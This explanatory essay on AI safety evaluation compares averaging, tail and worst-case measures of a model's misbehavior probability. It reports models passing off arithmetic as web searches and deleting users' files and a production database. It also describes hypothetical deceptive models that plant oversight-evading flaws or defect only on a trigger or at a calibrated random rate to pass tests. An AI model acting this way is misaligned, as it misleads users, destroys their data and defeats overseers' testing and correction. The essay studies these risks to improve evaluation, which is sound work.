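# Average, Tail or Worst Case: Matching the Measure of an AI Model's Misbehavior to the Threat

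## What is being measured, and three ways a model can do harm

Safety evaluation of AI models measures how often a model does things that its developers or the public do not want, such as explaining how to make a poison, deceiving a user or destroying files. The results are usually percentages. Each percentage combines many separate probabilities, one for every situation the model might encounter, and someone has to decide how to combine them. An evaluator can average over everyday use, look only at the rarest and worst situations, or estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. These figures can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model, so it matters which one people mean when they call a model safe.

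### Why a model has a probability of misbehaving

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different responses. Usually only the wording changes, but occasionally the model refuses a request one time and complies the next.

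*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior testing one response per request can miss. The researchers gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to trick the models into answering. They first had the software always choose the most probable token, which gives each request a single fixed response. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they instead drew 10,000 responses to every request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on the single response but a lower rate, 63.9%, with repeated sampling. Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, still went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

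These percentages count requests. The share of harmful responses was far lower, since for some requests only one response in thousands was harmful. An automated judge scored the responses, and a single false alarm in 10,000 tries would be enough to count a request as harmful, so the higher figures may be somewhat inflated. Still, the gap is so wide that judging errors probably don't explain all of it. For many requests that a model seems to refuse, a harmful response is unlikely but possible.

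Everything that reaches the model before it responds is its *context*, written x: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the output of any tools, the contents of any files. The *misbehavior probability*, p(x), is the chance that one response sampled in context x shows a given bad behavior:

p(x) = Pr[ B(o) = 1 ]

Here o is the sampled response, and B(o) is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. A model has a different p(x) for each behavior, and its value also depends on who or what judges the responses.

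Small changes of context can change p(x) greatly, so its value at one point reveals little about a model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning. Phi-4, one of the five models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question became how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 0.19. This pair is extreme because it compares the original with the worst of its 25 rewordings, but shifts of several orders of magnitude occurred across the whole set.

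### Which contexts count, and how bad the behavior is

So an evaluator needs many contexts and has to decide where to get them. One natural source is real use. Let D be the distribution of contexts in real use, and let w(x) be the share made up by context x. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) approximates D for ChatGPT by sampling past conversations and cutting each one off after a user's message. A new model then writes the next response. The sample covers only part of real use, since it leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside developers' programs.

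Many safety tests draw on a different distribution, one made difficult on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with that family of models, includes figures for both difficult and ordinary conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of cases on a set of difficult conversations. The forecast for the same model in ordinary traffic was 0.07% of conversation turns, about seventy times lower. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

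A third option is to invent a prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed recipe and estimate how often models give extremely long responses. Their estimates varied substantially with both the recipe and the model. They conclude that such a probability depends on the model and the prompt distribution together, and they present their figures as controlled reference measures, making no claim about real use.

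*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) makes a related criticism of tests of a model's tendencies, such as flattery or appetite for risk. These tests often reduce behavior to one statistic that shifts with the benchmark's mix of situations. The paper instead estimates the tendency separately from the test items, and its estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. It studied broad dispositions using simple multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a failure that appears in one context in a million.

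*Severity* is how much harm a response does if it occurs. A rude remark and a leaked password can both count as misbehavior, and p(x) alone does not distinguish between them. One way to include severity is to give each response a score, s(o), and count only those that reach a threshold τ, so that B(o) = 1 when s(o) ≥ τ. Raising the threshold leaves fewer, more severe events. Eshra and colleagues define their target events this way, although they use simple severity scores based on the number of tokens in a response and how much it repeats itself. OpenAI grades the conduct of its coding agents by level. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor that quotes the GPT-5.6 card, level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", including deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems.

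### Four aggregation rules

An *aggregation rule* turns the misbehavior probabilities of many contexts into one number. Four of them recur in the literature under various names.

The *traffic-weighted mean* is the average of p(x), with each context weighted by how often it occurs in real use:

M = Σ w(x) · p(x)

If the mean is 0.001, one response in a thousand misbehaves across all traffic. OpenAI is estimating M when it forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

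The *reachable worst case* is the highest chance of misbehavior that an attacker with stated access, skill and number of attempts can bring about. If A is the set of strategies open to that attacker and N the number of attempts, then

W(N) = max over a in A of Pr[ at least one of N attempts succeeds under strategy a ]

The weights w(x) have dropped out because the attacker doesn't care how rarely other people type the same thing. The limits on access, skill and attempts do matter. With no limit on attempts, for example, any request with p(x) above zero succeeds eventually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a version of this rule in tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and for a budget of n attempts the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. Such a test covers only the attacks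 its makers could think of, so the success rate it measures is a lower bound on the attacker's true success rate.

The *tail quantile* is the value of p(x) that only a stated small share of contexts exceeds. Jones and colleagues write it as Q(n), the threshold for the top 1/n of contexts:

Pr[ p(x) ≥ Q(n) ] = 1/n, for x drawn from D

When n is one million, Q(n) is roughly the value of p(x) in the most dangerous of a million contexts that users happen to supply.

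The *tail average* is the mean over the worst stated share of cases. Statisticians know it as conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

T(n) = E[ p(x) | p(x) ≥ Q(n) ]

(The formula needs a small correction if many contexts sit exactly at the threshold.) *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains why the tail average is preferable to a quantile. A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond that point are, so it often understates the danger. The paper applies the tail average to scores of how harmful each response is, and the same definition works for p(x). The mean, the tail quantile and the tail average all summarize the distribution of p(x) over real use, while the reachable worst case depends on what an attacker can do.

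### Two questions, three threats

Which of these rules to use depends on whether someone is choosing inputs to cause the harm and whether people can correct it afterwards, for instance by retraining or withdrawing the model.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately tries to get the model to cause or assist. Jones and colleagues give the example of a user who wants instructions for making chlorine gas and rewords the request after each refusal. Someone other than the user can also choose the inputs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads them and acts against its user.

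At other times a model misbehaves without anyone trying to make it do so, which is called *spontaneous misalignment*. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, in which the model did arithmetic with its web browser tool and behaved as if it had run a search. Users had not asked it to act this way. GPT-5.4 still did it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. Each instance does a small but real harm, because a reader may trust a figure more when it seems to come from a source. The developer can find the pattern in its records and train it away.

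Retraining a model cannot restore files it has already deleted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted user files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases. The users had given the model full access to their computers with no protective barrier. The model wiped the entire home directory while trying to redefine a variable that held a directory's location, and two developers complained publicly of irreversible losses. OpenAI had noted in its card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that a harmless-looking instruction like "clean the folder" can mask a dangerous operation.

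How much of a loss can be undone often depends on things outside the model. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misread a routine task. PocketOS, a rental software company, had a 30-hour outage and lost significant data, though later reports describe the data as restored.

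An *irreversible catastrophe* is far more serious than deleted files. It is harm so large and lasting that retraining or withdrawing the model afterwards cannot correct it. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about safety work at Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical way a model might cause one. Training rewards a coding model for getting its changes accepted. Its developers later trust it with wider permissions, and it plants a flaw in the company's code that lets it release further changes without oversight. Part of the damage in this scenario is that the developers lose the means to correct it.

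The two questions are independent of each other, so they make four cells:

| | People can correct the harm afterwards | Nobody can correct the harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody chooses inputs to cause harm** | Ordinary failure: a model passes off its own arithmetic as a search result | Spontaneous catastrophe: a model disables the oversight that could have stopped it |
| **Somebody chooses inputs to cause harm** | Ordinary misuse: a model helps write a scam email | Catastrophic misuse: a model helps someone make a weapon of mass killing |

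There is no sharp line between the columns. A scam victim may never recover the money, and chlorine gas can kill. But in these cases, unlike those in the right-hand column, the rest of society can absorb the damage and the developer can still act to prevent a repetition. The lower right cell is there because misuse can also be catastrophic. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future general-purpose agents with the wrong goals pose catastrophic risks, and that agents which faithfully do what their users want create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

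Some harms fit none of the cells. Dragan sorts threats into misuse, accidents, "optimized misalignment" (a model competently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend) and systemic risks, and says the systemic ones are really hard. If a harm builds up from millions of responses that are each acceptable, it won't show up in p(x) for any x, so no rule for combining the p(x) values can detect it.

### The matching thesis

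The *matching thesis* is the view that the aggregation rule should depend on the threat. On this view, the right measure for misuse is the worst case that an attacker can reach. For ordinary harms, which nobody intends and people can correct, it is the traffic-weighted mean. For irreversible catastrophes, it is the extreme tail.

The thesis gives three instructions for four cells. Catastrophic misuse falls under both the first and the last instruction, which may conflict. Some people would not divide the work this way at all. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) requires all alignment research to bound the probability and size of worst-case outcomes, because average performance does not describe what matters when losses have a long tail. On that view, a good average is never enough to call a model aligned, even if most of its failures are correctable.

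A released model faces all these threats at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports forecast rates per 100,000 conversation turns, a worst-case score against persistent jailbreakers, and a chain of safeguards against severe harm, each in its own section. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. If the matching thesis is right, it is unclear whether a model can still be called simply "aligned" or "not aligned", or whether anyone who uses these words must say which threat they mean.

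## When average behavior is enough: arguments from the stakes

Under the matching thesis, an average is enough for ordinary harms because people can correct them. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, developed this intuition into an argument in 2021. He wanted a part of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) that researchers could work on separately, and he chose the part where no single decision matters much.

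### Low-stakes decisions

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Under that condition, developers can train the system on the decisions that come up in practice, without having to foresee the tricky ones. When the world changes, the system may handle unfamiliar inputs badly until developers add those cases to the training data and retrain it. Each bad decision in the meantime does little harm, so the total harm is small too.

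The argument fails if the AI can interfere with the correction. Christiano's definition therefore requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control. A coding agent that can disable its own monitoring doesn't meet this definition, even if its usual mistakes are trivial.

### The regret bound

The formal version concerns a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any one decision can cost. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, so that each decision can draw only on data at least k decisions old. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, within

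O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor", and the examples below take that factor to be 1. Researchers in online learning, the study of systems that keep learning as they act, call such a loss *regret*.

Christiano measures the loss from a single decision by comparing two futures. In one, the system does what it actually did, and in the other, it does what an aligned system would have done. In both, it behaves perfectly from then on. Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so the differences add up exactly to the total loss. No single difference is larger than ρ, and training can work on reducing each one. The limit ρ has to hold whatever went wrong earlier. If nine errors are harmless but a tenth on top of them brings down a power grid, ρ has to be large enough to cover the loss of the grid.

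Suppose a firm worth $10 million uses a model to decide on refunds. A wrong decision costs at most $1, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the bound is 1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $100,000, which is 1% of the firm's value, or ten cents a decision. Over 100 million decisions, it rises to $1 million but falls to one cent a decision. The bound is useless early on, because over the first 10,000 decisions it allows a loss of $10,000, the most the firm could lose if every decision were wrong.

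Now suppose the model can also sign contracts, and a bad one costs up to $100,000. Then ρk is $10 million, the whole value of the firm, and the bound over a million decisions is $10 billion, which is useless because it far exceeds what the firm can lose. Faster retraining helps only up to a point. If one decision can destroy the firm, ρ equals everything at stake, and even retraining after every decision leaves the bound at or above that amount. Christiano likewise says the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

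In practice k can be large. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 and still turned up in GPT-5.4. The delay was tolerable because each instance did little harm.

### What the bound assumes

The proof needs a convex loss function, which is roughly one shaped like a single bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the bottom. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, and mathematicians usually can't prove much of this kind about them. Christiano's partly heuristic answer is that if training fails to find the best possible model, this handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He added that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory, and that he would change his mind if later ones didn't.

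The bound also assumes that somebody can score decisions correctly. Christiano set up the low-stakes case to isolate this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Filan gives the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. The company has to reward the robot for decisions that raise long-run profit, but nobody there can be sure which decisions those are.

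A world of small decisions can still end badly if the scores are wrong. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, that world can deteriorate one piece at a time. His earlier essay *What failure looks like* describes how this might happen in law enforcement. Complaints fall and people report feeling safer, at first perhaps for good reasons, but eventually because the system hides its failures and suppresses complaints. A traffic-weighted mean based on complaints would improve the whole time.

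Low stakes therefore make an average sufficient only if it measures the right thing. This condition is fairly easy to meet for calculator hacking, because a developer can check the records to see whether a search took place. It is much harder to meet for advice whose effects take years to appear.

### When a failure cannot be taken back

In 2018 Christiano had made the opposite case for high-stakes systems. He argued that powerful systems may quickly do irreversible damage when they fail, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. Developers, he said, need to ensure that a system doesn't have even a small probability of failing too badly, including on unfamiliar inputs. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible.

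The two arguments are compatible. Christiano splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, and in 2021 he was working on the first because he could define it precisely. In 2016 he had sketched a way to score a system that faces both. In that sketch, a catastrophe is an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The system gets one score for its probability of ever causing a catastrophe and another for its total reward if it never does, and no amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe.

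That is close to the matching thesis, since it uses an average for everyday performance and a much stricter measure for disasters. But Christiano differs from the thesis on which cases need the stricter measure.

### Benign and malign failures

Christiano distinguishes between benign and malign failures. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or end up serving an outside attacker. He compares such failures to computer security holes, which create openings for destructive people but don't systematically work against human values. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent and applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended.

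Christiano demands worst-case guarantees only against malign failures. He considers them an existential risk even in a world with no other dangerous technology, whereas benign failures become that serious only when the situation is already dangerous. He also thinks it may be possible to rule out malign failures, because never choosing an action cleverly designed to break the training process is a much simpler requirement than classifying every conceivable image correctly. A system can also keep a wide margin of safety by staying well away from anything irreversible.

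A malign failure should also leave traces. Training makes a network intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data. He argues that any part capable of competent sabotage must therefore have been doing something during training, and that researchers may be able to find it by looking inside the model. He warns that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, takes a similar position in *AI Alignment 2018 2019 Review*. Shah argues that robustness to arbitrary mistakes is too much to ask, since humans don't have it either. But an agent should stay *corrigible* even in the worst case, meaning that it should still try to keep people in control.

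The boundary isn't always sharp. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that satisfies them best. A slightly wrong prediction is at first an ordinary error, but the search turns it into competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

This division conflicts with the matching thesis, which calls for measuring misuse by the reachable worst case. Christiano counts a model that serves an attacker as a benign failure, and he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. On his view, a jailbroken model's help with a scam email is a flaw worth fixing, but nobody should demand a guarantee that it will never happen.

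Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the reachable worst case is limited by the attacker's access, skill and attempts, and measuring it doesn't commit anyone to driving it to zero. The disagreement over catastrophic misuse is harder to resolve. Christiano wrote in 2018, when no language model could give a would-be poisoner much help, and he allowed that benign failures can be existential in high-stakes situations. A model that can substantially help someone build a weapon of mass killing creates such a situation by itself. The distinction between benign and malign failures then matters for diagnosing the fault, but it is a poor reason for a looser standard.

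*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack, including game-playing systems far better than any human, and that this poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Many proposals use one model to grade another's work during training. If the grader has a blind spot, training can push the other model toward exploiting it, so a benign failure in the grader may produce a malign one in the model it grades.

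Guarantees against malign failures are also hard to get. One method Christiano suggests is adversarial training, in which developers train an adversary to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then train the model to behave well on those inputs. He points out that some failures will probably escape any search. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, for example, the 21st takes about 24 days and the 40th about 35,000 years. The world outside the laboratory is far more complex than any training procedure and may trigger failures that the search would never find. Even if a model met the standard, its developers might have no way of knowing.

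### A model that chooses its moment

In a spontaneous catastrophe, nobody is attacking the model. If the model merely makes mistakes, the catastrophe is a matter of chance, and its probability depends on how often the dangerous context comes up and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. This reasoning fails for a deceptive model, which behaves well in tests because passing them helps it pursue some other goal. Such a model selects the cases in which things go wrong, as an attacker would.

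In his interview with Filan, Daniel Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described two ways a model might do this. It could wait for a clear sign that it is in real use. Or, if it can't tell tests from real use, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that it will probably get through testing but often enough that it will misbehave at some point during a much longer deployment.

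Christiano's example of a clear sign is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors will pass every test, because the testers can't produce them. Someone may publish the factors one day, and the model could then easily check them by multiplying. A model could also use the date as a simpler trigger.

For a model like this, p(x) could be zero in every context the testers try and close to one in the context that triggers its misbehavior. The traffic-weighted mean and every tail quantile measured before release would then be zero. This is a problem for the thesis's advice to judge irreversible catastrophes by the extreme tail. The tail of a test sample is informative only if the model can't distinguish the sample from real use, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test,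 undermines that condition.

Random misbehavior is easier to analyze. Suppose the model faces n tests and then m real decisions, can't tell them apart, and behaves well each time with probability q. It succeeds if it behaves in every test and then misbehaves at least once in real use, which has probability

qⁿ(1 − qᵐ)

This is largest when qᵐ = n/(n + m), so under its best strategy the model has an m/(m + n) chance of misbehaving in deployment. With 10,000 tests and a million real decisions, that strategy is to misbehave about once in 217,000 decisions. The model then has a 95% chance of passing all the tests and a 99% chance of misbehaving later. Its average rate of misbehavior is under five in a million, which would be excellent if the misbehavior were rude remarks. If the developers could run 100 tests for every real decision, the chance of misbehavior in deployment under the model's best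 strategy would fall to about 1%, but few could afford to run that many tests for a widely used model.

Ziegler's team tried to train for both dangers on a harmless task, with injury standing in for catastrophe. A language model continued fan fiction stories one sentence at a time, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which somebody suffered a new injury. People wrote stories to fool the classifier, GPT-3 reworded examples to produce more, and the team trained the classifier on its mistakes.

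The team measured how often injuries got past the classifier on ordinary stories, which loosely corresponds to random misbehavior, and how hard it was to find stories that fooled the classifier, which loosely corresponds to waiting for a sign. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training did not improve reliability on ordinary stories, and it helped against the kinds of attack the team had trained on but probably not against many others. The experiment provides some evidence of how hard it was to achieve high reliability with the methods of 2022, but not of how a deceptive model would behave, because neither model was deceptive.

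Filan also raised the possibility that a model might steer the world into an unfamiliar situation and fail only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behavior, which oversight should catch. People may still be able to intervene at that earlier stage, but someone has to recognize what the model is doing.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at ARC, the center Christiano founded, argues that models differ from nature because training has optimized their internal numbers to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Developers can therefore learn from samples how often people ask for homework help, but they shouldn't assume that a model's unseen behavior resembles the behavior they have seen. The overview instead proposes estimating the chance of catastrophe from the model's internal workings.

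### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has argued that people who assume the worst about AI often mix up several reasons for doing so. Some are reasons to expect a bad outcome, while others are reasons to work on the bad case even if it is unlikely.

The clearest reason to expect the worst is that something is optimizing against you. If an unaligned AI proposes a plan and ten smart people check it for hidden flaws, Shlegeris expects the AI to find one they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible plans would be disastrous, the AI is looking for exactly those. The same reasoning applies to a human attacker, which supports the thesis's use of the reachable worst case for misuse.

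A bad outcome can also be likely without an adversary, because most of the possibilities are bad. Shlegeris's example is training, which might produce a misaligned model because most of the models it could find are misaligned. No adversary is steering training toward one, so if half the models it might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. He admits to having confused this case with the adversarial one. The chance of getting a misaligned model depends on how common such models are, but once training has produced one, reasoning about its choice of actions requires considering the worst case.

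Many unlikely mishaps can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the workers who label an AI's training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

Cryptographers have a different reason for assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but the assumption is simple, and a method that survives it will also work in every easier situation. Likewise, if a model's p(x) stays below one in a million in every possible context, its traffic-weighted mean is also below one in a million, whatever its users ask. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often make pessimistic assumptions for the same reasons, without believing them.

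A worst-case requirement is easier to state, but it can be much harder to satisfy. No learning system can predict well in every conceivable world, so a researcher who assumes the worst about everything may end up with an impossible problem. Considering only malign failures, as Christiano does, is one way to keep the requirement achievable. A worst-case assumption adopted for convenience is also not evidence that the worst case will happen.

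Even someone who cares only about averages has a reason to study the worst cases, if they are averaging harm rather than counting failures. Suppose one decision in 100 million causes $100 billion of damage. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every decision, far more than $1 refund errors could add, however frequent they were. Yet a random sample of a million decisions has only about a 1% chance of containing such a case, and without one the estimated cost will look tiny. Searching for the worst cases and weighting them by how often they occur gives a better estimate of the same average. The weights are hard to find, though, because you can't tell from finding a disaster in a search how often it would happen in real use.

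## The mathematics of averages, tails and worst cases

The mean, the tail quantile and the tail average differ only in how much weight they give to the contexts where a model behaves worst. Three invented models show how much the choice of measure matters.

### Three models

Model A misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 responses, whatever the context.

In ordinary contexts, Model B misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 responses. But some people know how to craft contexts in which it misbehaves half the time, and these contexts make up 1 in 100,000 of its traffic.

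In ordinary contexts, Model C misbehaves in one of every million responses. But in one of every 10 million contexts, it always misbehaves and causes irreversible harm. Users can't create these contexts, which might depend, for example, on a rare coincidence inside the company's servers.

Model A's traffic-weighted mean is 10⁻³. For B, ordinary contexts contribute about 10⁻⁵ and crafted ones 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. For C, the two parts are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. By this measure A is about 67 times worse than B and 900 times worse than C. Other measures give different answers:

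| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.000015 | 0.0000011 |
| Tail quantile, one in a million | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Tail average, worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Tail average, worst 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attacker's chance of success in 100 tries | 9.5% | almost 100% | 0.01% |

### One family of measures

Imagine lining up all the contexts in a model's traffic from the safest to the most dangerous. Let q(u) be the misbehavior probability at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1, so that q(0.5) is the median. Each of the three measures is then a weighted average of these quantiles:

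R = ∫ q(u) ψ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights ψ(u) are never negative and add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on one position gives a quantile. The tail average T(k), taken over the worst 1/k of contexts, uses a weight of k inside that tail and zero outside it.

Statisticians call measures of this kind *distortion risk measures*. Wang introduced the class using an idea from Yaari's "dual theory" of choice under risk, according to *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026). *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* uses these measures to limit how harmful a language model's responses are, and lets the user choose the weights.

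The choice between a quantile and a tail average matters for Model C. Its dangerous contexts make up only a tenth of the worst one-millionth of contexts, so the quantile at that level is 0.000001, the same as if they didn't exist. The tail average at that level is 0.1.

Quantiles can also mislead when someone adds up risks. Suppose two independent services each have a 0.9% chance of losing $1 million. The 99% quantile of each service's loss is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. But the chance that at least one of them has a loss is about 1.8%, so the 99% quantile of their combined loss is $1 million. A company could make its risk seem to vanish by splitting one service into two. With tail averages, the risk of the whole is never more than the sum of the risks of its parts. According to *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014), the same is true of any measure in the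 family whose weights never fall as the cases get worse.

A measure can also combine the mean and the tail. With half the weight on the mean and half on the worst 1 in 10 million contexts, A scores 0.001, B about 0.25 and C about 0.5.

### Making dangerous contexts more common

There is another way to calculate the tail average, which mathematicians call its dual form. Recall that w(x) is the share of traffic that context x makes up. Now let an opponent change the shares to v(x), with one restriction: no context may become more than k times as common as it was. The tail average is the highest mean the opponent can produce:

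T(k) = max Σ v(x) · p(x), where 0 ≤ v(x) ≤ k · w(x) and Σ v(x) = 1

When k = 100,000, the opponent can turn all of Model B's traffic into crafted contexts, so the mean rises to 0.5. Model C's dangerous contexts can grow from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, which raises its mean to about 0.01. The opponent can't raise Model A's mean, because all its contexts are alike. When k = 1, the shares can't change and the result is the ordinary mean. As k grows without limit, the result approaches the highest p(x) anywhere in the traffic.

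The tail average is therefore a way to prepare for traffic that differs from what an evaluator measured. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes it as the average loss in the worst-off group of a given size. For a chatbot, that group could be the 1% of users it serves worst, even if nobody knows in advance who they are.

In the dual form, no context can count more than k times its usual share, so the tail average lies between the mean and k times the mean. This bound also appears in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026). If a model's mean is one in a billion, its average over the worst 1 in 100,000 contexts is at most one in 10,000. For Model B the upper bound is 1.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

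*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for systems that take many steps. The tail average of the total loss equals the highest expected loss that an opponent can cause by changing the probabilities of what happens at each step, within one budget for the whole sequence. With k = 100, the opponent could make two successive mishaps each ten times more likely, or one mishap a hundred times more likely, but couldn't make mishaps a hundred times more likely at every step.

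A human attacker isn't bound by these rules and can write a jailbreak that nobody has yet typed, whereas reweighting can only make existing contexts more common. But no attacker can reach C's worst contexts, even though they occur in traffic. The worst case an attacker can reach can therefore be higher or lower than the worst case in the traffic, and no choice of k will convert one into the other.

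The attack figures in the table assume that the attacker makes N independent attempts in the context that suits them best. If p is the probability of misbehavior in that context, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 100 attempts, that chance is 9.5% for A and 0.01% for C, where the attacker can use only ordinary contexts. Against B, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Real attackers change their approach as they go, so researchers fit curves to attack results instead of relying on this formula.

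### The objection that expected harm is enough

Someone who thinks in terms of costs and benefits may see no need to measure tails. On this view, C seems harmless on the mean only because its irreversible act counts as just one more error. If each failure is weighted by the harm it does, an ordinary average will give serious failures enough weight.

Suppose an ordinary error counts as 1 and C's rare act counts as s. Then C's expected harm per response is

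10⁻⁶ + s × 10⁻⁷

This exceeds B's mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ when s is above 140, and A's mean of 10⁻³ when s is above 9,990. An irreversible catastrophe is surely worse than 9,990 rude remarks, so C is the worst of the three. B also becomes worse than A if each failure in its crafted contexts counts as more than 198 ordinary errors because it helps somebody commit a serious crime.

The arithmetic of severity weighting is almost the same as that of the tail average. Counting each failure in C's dangerous contexts 9,990 times raises its mean to A's level, and so does making those contexts 9,990 times more common. But severity weighting gives more weight to failures that do great harm, while the tail average gives more weight to contexts where failure is likely. If C's rare act were misspelling a customer's name, its tail average over the worst 1 in 10 million contexts would still be 1, but its expected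 harm would be tiny.

I think the objection is partly right, in that anyone who knows how severe each failure is and how often it happens can rank the three models without using a tail.

### Tails over contexts and tails over harm

The tail of p(x) consists of the contexts in which misbehavior is most likely. It is easily confused with a tail over severity, which consists of the most harmful individual responses and is measured by averaging their harm.

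If each response counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, averaging only the worst responses gives almost no information beyond the mean. The worst 1/k of responses contains as many failures as will fit, so its average is k times the mean, up to a maximum of 1. Over the worst 1% of responses, A scores 0.1, B 0.0015 and C 0.00011, so they rank in the same order as they do by the mean. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, describe a related problem in training. When each prediction is either right or wrong, a method that guards against the worst outcomes may only give more weight to every mistake, including those due to chance. They instead average the loss within each context, then look at the worst contexts.

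Scoring responses by severity makes the tail over responses informative. If an ordinary error scores 1 and C's rare act scores a million, the worst 1 in 10 million responses have an average score of 1 for A, 1 for B and a million for C.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses another tail measure, which takes the worst share of a model's possible responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. With a share of 1 in 1,000, the three invented models score 1 for A, about 0.01 for B and 0.001 for C. But over the worst 1 in 1,000 contexts, B is the worst, at 0.005. A paper that reports a "tail risk" should therefore state whether it sorted contexts, responses or amounts of harm.

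The distinction also affects how to run a test. A hypothetical Model D always fails in 1 context in 1,000 and never in the others. With one response from each of a million contexts, A and D would both produce about a thousand failures, so the tester has to run the same contexts again to tell them apart. Duchi and colleagues note that repeated testing is infeasible when each case is a unique individual, but a tester can give a language model the same prompt as many times as the budget allows.

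### The chance of at least one failure

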